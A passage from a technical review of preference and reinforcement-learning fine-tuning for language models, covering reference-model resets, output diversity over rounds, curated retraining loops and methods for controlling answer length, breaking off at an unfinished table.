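$$\pi_{i+1}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \pi_i(y)^{1/\beta}$$

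and the same answer would rise to 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84. It would still approach 1, only more slowly. With $\beta = 2$ it would settle at 0.69. In this loop, a fixed reference limits the narrowing only if $\beta$ is above 1.

Most rounds also stop before they reach the optimum. If each round in the example covers half of the remaining distance in log-odds, then after five rounds the policy is at 80/20 with a fixed reference and 95/5 with resets. Because rounds stop early, the number of resets alone overstates how far the policy has moved.

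A small KL coefficient allows collapse even if the reference never changes. With $\beta = 0.001$, the same reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A by $e^{200}$ in the first round, so later resets have no diversity left to remove. Collapse also occurred with equal rewards and a fixed reference in GX-Chen and colleagues' 1-or-2 task.

### The case for resetting

The main argument for resetting the reference is that a fixed one eventually holds back learning. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, introduced resets for this reason. Its follow-up, *Scaling Up RL*, reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on and shrink the policy updates. To counter this, a hard reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's stored statistics.

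The recipe trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following problems. Training took eight consecutive runs and roughly 16,000 GPU hours. The developers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

The first two runs give the clearest evidence about resets. When the developers extended the first run without a reset, its score on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. Validation scores kept rising after they reset the reference and the optimiser and continued with the same settings. Later runs also changed the training data, the reward, the number of samples per prompt or the maximum length, so it is harder to attribute their gains to resets.

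It is surprising that the penalty could dominate with a coefficient of only 0.0001. The estimator may be responsible. The recipe's loss used $K_3$, which grows in proportion to the reference probability divided by the policy probability. If a token had a probability of 0.5 under the reference and has 0.00001 under the policy, $K_3$ is about 50,000, and the penalty on that token is 5 even after applying the coefficient. Such tokens are rare, but a few hundred long responses contain over a million tokens, and the recipe's high sampling temperature made unlikely ones more common. A reset returns the ratio to 1 for every token. If this is the cause, a more stable estimator might reduce the need for resets.

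Clearing the optimiser could also explain the recovery, because no run reset the optimiser or the reference alone. The recovery also doesn't show that diversity survived, because *Scaling Up RL* tracked entropy and accuracy but did not count how many different correct solutions the model gave to a problem.

Ackermann and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference more carefully. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with a proxy reward model and judged the results with a larger gold reward model. Neither arm reset the policy. One arm kept the reference fixed, and the other reset it to the latest policy every 200 steps. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each arm on this task. For Pythia 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. In a second set of experiments on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions,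 GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences and judged the answers. The table shows how often each model's answer beat a reference answer.

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
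| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets brought large gains for three of the four summarisation models but no consistent gain on AlpacaFarm. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted 500 or 1,000 steps with early stopping, so resetting every 200 steps allowed few resets. The quality of the reward model may also matter. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with new reward models, resets lost twice and won once, 42.4% to 38.5%, with the most accurate reward model.

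They also tested whether resets help only because they weaken the penalty. One control kept the original reference but lowered the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which should give the same optimum as resets. This schedule did better than a constant coefficient but worse than resets. In another comparison, a fixed reference with $\beta = 0.06$ and resets with $\beta = 0.3$ reached similar proxy rewards by step 1,200, but resets gave a clearly higher gold reward.

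In their explanation, the proxy reward climbs quickly early in each round and the gradients are large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small parameter changes affect the reward less. The reward model also ranked the policy's responses more accurately there. A reset then lets the next round start from that region and keeps the policy near it, whereas a weaker penalty to the original model does not. Longer rounds gave better results, which is consistent with this explanation. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL term, won more comparisons than resets at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm.

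The $\beta/i$ control is not exact, however. It assumes a reverse-KL penalty, but the training library that Ackermann and colleagues used puts $K_3$ in the loss, and the average gradient of $K_3$ at each token is that of forward KL. Under forward KL, five rounds with resets in the A/B example end at 98/2, while a fixed reference with $\beta/5$ ends at 93/7. Resets may therefore have let the policy move further than the schedule did. The extra movement probably does not explain the whole gain from resets, because they also outperformed every constant coefficient in a plot of gold reward against distance from the starting model.

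Trust-region DPO resets DPO's reference to the current policy after a set number of updates. The resets are meant to prevent a known fault of DPO, which often lowers the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones. In the summarisation experiments, trust-region DPO scored slightly below ordinary DPO on the two Pythia models (45.5% against 45.9%, and 66.6% against 68.0%) and slightly above it on the two Qwen models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO benefits less from resets because it has no separate reward model, and so no reward-model errors that a flatter region could help it avoid.

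DPO's target narrows with resets in the same way. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, DPO raises the log-odds of A over B by $1/\beta$ relative to the reference. After the developer resets the reference, training on the same pairs raises the log-odds by another $1/\beta$. Iterative DPO that uses the previous round's policy as its reference, as Chen and colleagues did, compounds these increases by design.

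### The case for returning to the start

A developer also has to choose which policy each round starts from. In practice this can matter more than the choice of reference, because further training rarely restores an answer that the policy has stopped producing. In theory it makes no difference, since the penalised objective has the same optimum whatever the starting point.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to begin each of their four RLHF rounds: restarting from the supervised model, continuing from the latest policy, or averaging the weights of the policy from the start and end of the previous round. In every round, they collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions, refit the reward model, and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

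Restarting the policy each round was the most robust approach. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same method of combining preference data, restarted policies improved every round. Averaging weights led to steady improvement but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely. It worked better with a larger reward model.

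This experiment changed the starting point and the reference together, because the KL penalty compared each policy with its own starting point. The difference in results probably came from the starting point, because the penalty was so weak that it can hardly have held back any of the policies. With $\beta = 0.0001$, it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at a distance of 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), where first-round policies began to fail badly. The results therefore support restarting the policy, but they are poor evidence about which reference to use.

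The evidence about diversity is also indirect. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training partly to falling entropy, but their comparison measures gold reward and KL divergence. Restarting should still help preserve diversity, because each round begins with the supervised model's full diversity and can lose only what one round of training removes.

Restarting makes sense for RLHF because the refitted reward model carries over what earlier rounds revealed. With a verifiable reward, the automatic check is the same in every round, so a restart would repeat the first run with different random samples and discard skills that take thousands of steps to learn. Long training runs for reasoning models will therefore usually have to continue from the latest policy, which makes the choice of reference more important.

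One intermediate option is Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the original model, repeatedly pulling the policy back towards that model.

A developer could also move the reference only part of the way towards the latest policy. Suppose that after each round of the A/B example, the new reference averages the log-probabilities of the starting model and the latest policy. The optimum would then level off at 92/8, because the starting model always makes up half of the average. The weight averaging that Wolf and colleagues tested has no such limit. Each new starting point builds on the last, so the original model's influence fades, and the averaging slows the drift but does not stop it.

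### A count of distinct outputs over four rounds

In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) counted distinct outputs directly. Their method, SCoL, trains a model to store new information in its own weights. For each text passage, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lists up to 10 of its 28 layers, and a small update changes only those layers. The reward depends on how well the updated model answers questions about the passage, and the full version also deducts points for forgetting earlier passages.

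Each round covered 50 passages with 10 candidate lists for each. The developers paired better lists with worse ones and trained on the pairs with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. DPO keeps some incentive to widen the gap between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ however wide it already is, but IPO aims for a fixed gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g_w - g_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

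Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the values of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred and the rejected response. The developers used $\beta = 0.5$, which sets the gap to 1 and so multiplies the odds of the preferred list by 2.72. But they reset the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, so these increases could compound. If the same list kept winning, four rounds would multiply its odds by about 55.

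After each round, the developers counted how many different lists the model produced for 100 test passages. They also ran a version that selected modules (the attention or feed-forward half of a layer).

| Selection and reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, full reward | 64 | 82 | 39 | 5 |
| Layers, no deduction for forgetting | 85 | 85 | 69 | 33 |
| Modules, full reward | 93 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
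| Modules, no deduction for forgetting | 96 | 95 | 76 | 7 |

The paper's table of extended rounds swaps the two reward labels. The labels here follow the paper's text and its separate results for round two, which agree with each other. With the labels corrected, the paper's statement that the full reward led to faster collapse holds for layers but not for modules. For modules, the count fell from 95 to 7 without the deduction for forgetting and only from 100 to 63 with it.

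Outputs became less varied in all four versions between rounds two and four, so a reference in the loss did not preserve diversity. Accuracy was a poor indicator of this loss. For layers with the full reward, it rose from 35.4% to 36.5% over the same rounds, while the number of distinct lists fell from 82 to 5.

The counts compare one list per passage across 100 passages, so they measure diversity across prompts but not how many different lists the model would write for the same passage. Some narrowing may be harmless if a few layers suit almost any text. Always choosing the last ten layers retained old information nearly as well as the trained model did in round two (20.1% against 20.5%), though it was less accurate on new passages (28.8% against 35.4%).

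Wang and colleagues stopped their main experiments after two rounds for this reason and recommend better controls on diversity, including a KL penalty. They did not repeat the four rounds with the original model as the reference. One would expect compounding resets to cause the collapse, but the experiment cannot show that a fixed reference would have prevented it.

Of these studies, only the summarisation experiments varied the reference alone, and they measured reward rather than diversity. The most useful next experiment would test all four combinations of restarting or continuing the policy and fixing or moving the reference. Over $i$ rounds, the arms that reset the reference would need a coefficient about $i$ times as large to have the same optimum. Comparing PCMD on the same prompts at equal accuracy would show whether the choice of reference makes a difference.

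### Retraining on selected outputs

Mathematical work on self-consuming models examines a related loop with no explicit KL penalty. A model produces $K$ candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Something similar happens when users of image generators publish their favourite of several pictures and a later model trains on it.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) assume that a person choosing among a model's outputs picks each one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. As the number of candidates grows, retraining on the picks multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. This is the optimum of a KL-penalised round with $\beta = 1$ and the latest model as the reference. After $t$ rounds, the result matches a single round from the original model with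 $\beta = 1/t$. Repeated selection and retraining therefore acts like reward training with the reference reset every round, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

Each round changes the output probabilities less when there are fewer candidates, because choosing among $K$ candidates can multiply an output's probability by at most $K$. With the rewards from the A/B example, one round raises A's probability from 60% to 62.4% if the person chooses between two candidates, and to 64.7% if the number of candidates is unlimited.

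Ferbach and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, the model converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Any output that scores even slightly below the highest reward disappears. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original relative proportions. In the prime-number example, the wrong answer 15 would disappear and each of the four primes would end at 25%.

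That second result is fragile. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that small errors in the reward can completely change the outcome if the loop uses only selected outputs. For example, an error of 0.001 in favour of one prime adds 0.001 to its log-odds each round, and over enough rounds that prime displaces the others. The theorems also assume that each new model matches its training distribution exactly. With finite samples, the shares of tied outputs drift by chance, and an output that disappears from the training data may not come back.

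Mixing in data from a fixed reference changes the long-run outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the share of each round's training data that comes from the reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, and let $S(p_t)$ be the distribution of selected outputs from the model $p_t$. Then

$$p_{t+1} = \alpha\, p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\, S(p_t)$$

No output can now fall below $\alpha$ times its reference probability. In the A/B example, suppose a fifth of the data comes from the starting model and selection still multiplies the odds of A by 2.72 each round. The shares settle at about 88% A and 12% B, whereas resets alone drive B towards zero. Training on reference data amounts to a forward-KL penalty, so this method is a many-round version of the rehearsal that helped models retain older skills within a single run.

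Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop converges quickly to one stable distribution if the reference share $\alpha$ is above $1 - 1/K$. This condition requires reference data to make up more than half the data when choosing between two candidates, and more than about 94% when choosing among 16. It is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. As the number of candidates grows without limit, they find a single stable outcome for reference shares between 0 and 1, under further assumptions about the rewards. The lower limit of $\alpha$ times the reference probability applies at any share, so even a small amount of reference data gives some protection when the finite-$K$ theorem does not apply.

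The loop becomes harder to control if people's preferences shift towards what the model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, which resembles a policy that influences its own reward. Without reference data, the process can end with the model producing only one output, which users prefer, and any possible output can be that one. If the model and its users start close enough to one of these end states, they reach it, provided that no other output has the same features.

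Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the system instead has one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Their general bound is very conservative. At a moderate sharpness of user choice ($\tau = 1$ in their notation), it allows a round of selection to magnify differences between two models by a factor of 139, so a guarantee from this bound alone would need more than 99% reference data. The theorem shows that reference data can prevent lock-in, but it doesn't help much in choosing how much to use in practice.

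Mixing also preserves the reference model's mistakes. In the prime-number example, with a fifth of the data from the starting model, the wrong answer 15 keeps a probability of at least 4% however long training lasts. If an automatic check is available, the developer can remove wrong answers from the reference data before mixing it in. The lower limit then applies only to correct answers, and each of the four primes keeps a probability of at least 5%.

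## Removing length bias when training on preference pairs

Training on preference pairs can make answers longer because the preferred responses in the pairs happen to be longer, because the judge favours length, or because the loss sums scores over tokens. Correcting the loss and balancing the labels address different causes, so a developer should identify the cause before choosing a remedy.

### Finding where the bias enters

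A developer can check preference pairs for length bias before training by counting how often the preferred response is longer, and by how much. Some datasets use no judge and always label the response from the stronger of two models as preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured lengths in several sets of such pairs. When Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred response was longer in 81% of pairs, with a median difference of 524 characters. With OLMo 2 models of 32 billion and 1 billion parameters, it was longer in only 44%. Choosing a different pair of models can therefore remove this source of bias.

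To isolate the judge's effect on length, a developer can keep the same responses and change only the labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o with labels that always preferred the larger model's response. Training on GPT-4o's labels led to answers about 200 characters longer. Other judges may not need a length correction. The implicit reward that Chen and colleagues used favoured long responses, but when the same model graded responses against a written rubric, the best length correction was zero.

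Human labels are harder to interpret. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) examines MultiPref, a public dataset with about 31,000 judgements from 227 annotators. Annotators chose the longer response about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Some of those longer responses were presumably better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone cannot distinguish a shared bias towards length from a real advantage of length, because both predict exactly the same votes, so the developer has to decide how much of the preference to keep.

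They also propose testing trained models by comparing how often the implicit reward agrees with annotators on held-out pairs of clearly different lengths and on the remaining held-out pairs. After ordinary DPO, agreement on the pairs with different lengths was higher by 12.6 percentage points for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 9.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so both models had evidently learned to use length.

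### How the loss counts tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so DPO's implicit reward is a sum as well:

$$\text{implicit reward of } y = \beta D(y), \qquad D(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} d_t(y)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $d_t(y)$ is the log-probability of token $t$ under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The sum of $d_t(y)$ over all tokens, $D(y)$, is the log-ratio for the whole response. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.01 in a 400-token response and by 0.03 in a 100-token response. The sums are 4.0 and 3.0, so the long response has the higher implicit reward. Dividing each sum by $|y|$ gives 0.01 and 0.03, so the short response scores higher per token.

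Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested how the relative length of preferred responses affects DPO. They took 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset in which the preferred response was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set. With ordinary DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 when the preferred responses were longer and 40.6 when they were shorter. A modified loss that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses raised the lower score to 49.7. The pairs and labels were the same in both of these runs, so the improvement must come from the modified loss.

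Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that a long winner inflates a pair's margin and so increases its contribution to the update. But DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin, so an inflated margin reduces the weight. Any extra influence has to come from the number of tokens, since a 400-token response adds four times as many terms to the gradient as a 100-token one.

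The reference policy also cancels some of the dependence on length, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability under both the policy and the reference, and the log-ratio subtracts one from the other. *SimPO* (2024) found that average log-probability was less correlated with length after DPO than after training with a loss that had no reference policy or length normalisation.

### Subtracting a cost for length

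Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, deduct $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. The optimal policy under the KL penalty is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives length-regularised DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[D(y_w) - D(y_l)] + \alpha\,[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,]\Big)\Big]$$

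The length term discourages length despite its plus sign. Training fits the preference labels, and the term accounts for part of a long response's win, which leaves less for the policy to learn. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0, and its weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

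The log-ratios are still sums, so $\beta$ keeps its usual scale. The value of $\alpha$ is how much each extra token must raise the reward to be worthwhile. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an extra 100 tokens must raise the reward by at least 1, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons.

Park and colleagues tested the method on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In their dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. They attribute this to extrapolation beyond the lengths in the training pairs. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers, so keeping the policy close to the reference does limit length, but it also lowers quality. Runs with a small $\beta$ and a length term matched the answer length of runs with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were close to 20% better on dialogue and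 15% better on summaries. These policies had also moved further from the reference, which shows that a policy can move far from it without producing longer answers.

The length term can favour short answers too much. In experiments by Ferrara and colleagues, $\alpha = 0.005$ removed 77% of the tokens that DPO had added to the Qwen model's answers and 89% for Llama. At 0.02, a value from earlier work, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the starting length.

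Ferrara and colleagues argue that even the smaller value overcorrected, because agreement with annotators became 4 points lower on pairs with different lengths than on the rest. But this gap does not establish a preference for short answers, since a reward that ignores length could also produce it. Suppose such a reward agrees with annotators 73% of the time on pairs of similar length. If annotators favour longer responses by 1 in log-odds, agreement rises to 88% when the better response is longer and falls to 50% when it is shorter. The average is 69%, which is 4 points lower than on pairs of similar length.

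BA-DPO learns the size of the correction from the data. It adds a parameter $\theta$ to the margin when the winner is at least 1.5 times as long as the loser, and subtracts it when the loser is that much longer. During training, $\theta$ settled at about 0.8 for Qwen and 0.7 for Llama. The method removed about half of the length that DPO added, with no greater KL divergence from the reference. BA-DPO is less likely to overcorrect than a badly chosen $\alpha$, but we cannot tell from the votes whether the remaining half is bias or useful detail.

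### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of its response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{D(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{D(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)\right]$$

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) introduced this version and found that it shortened answers while still using a reference.

Averages are much smaller than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger. For two responses of equal length, the loss is identical to ordinary DPO with a coefficient of $\beta/|y|$. Setting $\beta = 5$ is equivalent to using 0.01 in ordinary DPO for 500-token responses and 0.0005 for 10,000-token responses. The loss therefore restrains changes in the total probability of responses less as they get longer.

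Length-normalised DPO can still shift probability towards long answers because it averages the reward over tokens. If a 400-token response and a 100-token response both gain 0.01 in log-probability per token, they receive the same reward, but the long response has become 55 times as likely as before and the short one only 2.7 times as likely.

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that answers can grow under this loss. It used the loss with $\beta = 5$ to train a one-billion-parameter mathematics model. The policy and the frozen reference both started from a model distilled from a larger one, and training made a single pass of 140 updates with 128 pairs each. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the same combination that favoured longer winners in the measurements above.

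Mean response length rose on all seven mathematics benchmarks, by between 19% and 59%. On AIME 2025, a competition for secondary-school students, it rose from 27,725 to 35,506 tokens. Prignano and colleagues say that averaging removes the length bias. It does remove it from the score in the loss, but evidently not from everything else that affects length. Two possible causes of the growth are longer winners in the training pairs and the weak effective coefficient. Without a comparison run using ordinary DPO, it is impossible to say whether averaging limited the growth.

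Some of the extra length was useful. With responses capped at 61,440 tokens, accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on four. On one of the four where it fell, a set of research-level problems, responses averaged 65,128 tokens under a higher cap, so the lower cap must have cut off many answers. Roughly doubling the context limit increased the gain on AIME 2025 from 3.4 to 7.7 points.

SimPO also averages over tokens but drops the reference policy:

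$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[m(y_w) - m(y_l)] - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $m(y)$ is the average log-probability of the response's tokens under the policy, and $\gamma$ is a constant target margin. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the rationale for this reward is that it ranks responses by the same average log-probability that governs generation, whereas DPO's ranking often disagrees with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ as example settings. The winner then reaches the target when its average log-probability is 0.2 above the loser's, which makes its typical token about 22% more likely. This $\beta$ is not comparable with the one in length-normalised DPO, because it multiplies the log-probability itself rather than the change from the reference model.

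At the start of training, every DPO pair has a margin of zero because the policy and the reference are identical. In SimPO, the quantity inside $\sigma$ starts close to $-\gamma$, according to *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025).

Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation but removes the pull towards the starting model. *SimPO* reports that KL divergence still stayed reasonably small. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* found that the policy could diverge drastically, with a risk of losing other abilities. It recommends length-normalised DPO in some situations, even though SimPO scored higher on most of its measures. DPO also has the same optimum as KL-penalised training, in which equally rewarded answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. SimPO has no such target, so how much diversity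 remains depends on the data and on how long training runs.

SimPO can also produce extremely short answers. When Lu and colleagues trained a Pythia model on dialogue, its answers averaged 14.8 tokens, compared with 250 after DPO. Where the preferred response offered to send links, the model replied only "Sure!". Its summaries averaged 31.9 tokens and won 33% of comparisons with the starting model. However, Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same across methods, and those settings may not suit SimPO, whose loss has a different scale.

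### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

The loss that Lu and colleagues propose, SamPO, keeps the sums but takes them over equal numbers of tokens. If the responses have $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens, it draws $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$ tokens at random from each and computes the margin from those:

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\sum_{t \in S_w} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \in S_l} d_t(y_l)\right], \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T_m$$

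In the earlier example, 100 tokens sampled from the long response sum to 1.0 and the short response still scores 3.0, so the short response ranks higher, as it does with averaging. SamPO keeps the reference model, and $\beta$ stays on a similar scale to that in ordinary DPO. On average, SamPO equals length-normalised DPO multiplied by the shorter length, with some noise from the random choice of tokens.

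Lu and colleagues preferred sampling because averaging hides variation between tokens. They also tested averaging, multiplying the result by the mean length of the two responses to restore the scale. With Tulu 2, averaging gave shorter answers than SamPO (283 tokens against 339) but a lower length-controlled win rate (14.5% against 17.6%).

The table shows mean answer lengths in tokens. The first two columns come from Lu and colleagues, who trained on UltraFeedback, and the last two from Ferrara and colleagues, who trained on MultiPref.

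| Training | Tulu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 | 421 | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 372 | 422 | 385 | 378 |
| DPO with a length term | 250 | 377 | 311 | 317 |
| SimPO | 336 | 375 | – | – |
| SamPO | 339 | 375 | 421 | 383 |

SamPO gave shorter answers than DPO on UltraFeedback but not on MultiPref, where the Qwen model's answers became even longer. The MultiPref annotators clearly favoured long responses, and SamPO's comparison of equal numbers of tokens does not change which response they chose. The length term held length down in all four models because it acts directly on the labels' bias towards length, which is also why it can shorten answers too much. SamPO showed no such collapse in these experiments. Llama 3's answers ended shorter than they started, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 32.0%.

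### Keeping length stable between rounds

In iterative training, the developer builds new pairs every round and can correct them before they reach the loss. Chen and colleagues did this in DICE, their method for repeated DPO on implicit rewards. They drew 16 responses per prompt and ranked them by

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x, y) = \beta D(y) - \alpha |y|$$

where $D(y)$ is again the log-ratio and $|y|$ is now the length in characters. They then searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the mean length difference between winners and losers closest to zero. In the first round, $\alpha = 0.023$ moved it from 1,031 to −21 characters.

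The correction improved a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, but doubling it went too far.

| $\alpha$ | Mean answer length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% | 9.1% |

The loss term from Park and colleagues did less well on the same model. The stronger of two settings reduced length to 2,030 characters, with a length-controlled win rate of 16.0%, and the weaker one did not shorten answers.

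The mean length difference can be near zero even when the pairs are biased on particular kinds of prompt. If winners were 500 characters longer than losers on half the prompts and 540 characters shorter on the other half, the mean difference would be −20 characters. Developers should therefore check the difference separately for each type of task, such as short factual questions and essays.

The gains did not last beyond the second round. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose to 20.7% in the second round and fell to 14.0% in the third. The rate for a model based on Llama 3 rose from 25.1% to 27.6%, then fell to 20.6%. Raw win rates also fell in the third round. Longer answers alone would not readily explain this, since they tend to raise raw win rates. Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts every round contributed. They also reset the reference each round, so errors in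 the implicit reward could accumulate. The three-round comparison reports win rates but not length, so it does not show whether the length correction kept working.

Meta-rewarding, which also trains the model as a judge, offers a longer record. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes four rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model wrote seven responses per prompt and graded each one eleven times. Instead of pairing the highest average score with the lowest, the developers chose the shortest response among those with scores in the range

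$$\left[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\right]$$

as the winner, and the longest response in the corresponding range at the bottom as the loser. If scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho = 0.4$, every response that scores at least 4.2 can win and every response at or below 3.8 can lose. A 1,800-character answer with a score of 4.3 would then beat a 2,400-character answer with a score of 5. Setting $\rho$ to zero turns the rule off.

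Answers averaged 1,943 characters before the first round and 1,949, 2,001, 2,064 and 2,003 after the four rounds. The length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. A self-rewarding loop that used the same rule but did not train the judge reached a win rate of 35.5%, and its answers also stayed close to 2,000 characters.

The developers tested the rule's effect only in the fourth round. Without it, answers in the meta-rewarding loop grew to 2,212 characters instead of shrinking to 2,003. The loops needed different settings, with $\rho = 0.4$ for meta-rewarding and 0.1 for self-rewarding. In the self-rewarding loop, raising $\rho$ to 0.3 shortened answers to 1,806 characters and lowered the raw win rate from 35.4% to 32.0%, but hardly changed the length-controlled rate. Filtering by a fixed limit of 2,500 characters gave lower raw and length-controlled win rates.

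A length penalty of the wrong size may achieve little. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a length penalty on the reward during iterative DPO reduced average length only from 1,709 to 1,689, and the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 13.1 to 12.2. Chen and colleagues adjusted the size of their penalty until the pairs balanced, which may explain why it had a larger effect.

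Lu and colleagues tested a narrower kind of iteration, which updates the reference model during training but keeps the same preference pairs. For Tulu 2, updating the reference model lengthened answers from 372 to 400 tokens with DPO but only from 339 to 347 with SamPO. Llama 3's answers became shorter with DPO and hardly changed with SamPO. On dialogue, however, the updates lengthened SamPO's answers from 113 to 138 tokens, so correcting the loss did not fully stabilise length even on fixed pairs. The 2026 experiments with BA-DPO and Limite each covered only one round of preference training, so the best evidence for stable length over several rounds is still the four-round results from 2024.

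## Controlling length in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses for every update, so developers cannot balance their lengths beforehand as they can with preference pairs. Length depends on which responses earn more reward and on how the loss weights their tokens. GRPO's original loss divides each response's loss by its length, which can make wrong answers longer.

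### Why dividing by length can lengthen answers

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Without clipping, the objective for $K$ responses to a prompt is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} w_{i,t}\,A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $y_i$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy generated it. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore costs 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the short ones get more reinforcement per token.

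The exact gradient of expected reward does not divide by response length, so each token should carry the full advantage $A_i$. Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ has the same effect as replacing $A_i$ with $A_i/|y_i|$.

The table shows the weight on each token for a group of four responses, in thousandths and without the common factor $1/K$. Two responses are correct and two are wrong, and each pair has one response of 500 tokens and one of 1,500. The correct responses have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Only comparisons within a row matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

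| Loss | Correct, 500 tokens | Correct, 1,500 tokens | Wrong, 500 tokens | Wrong, 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
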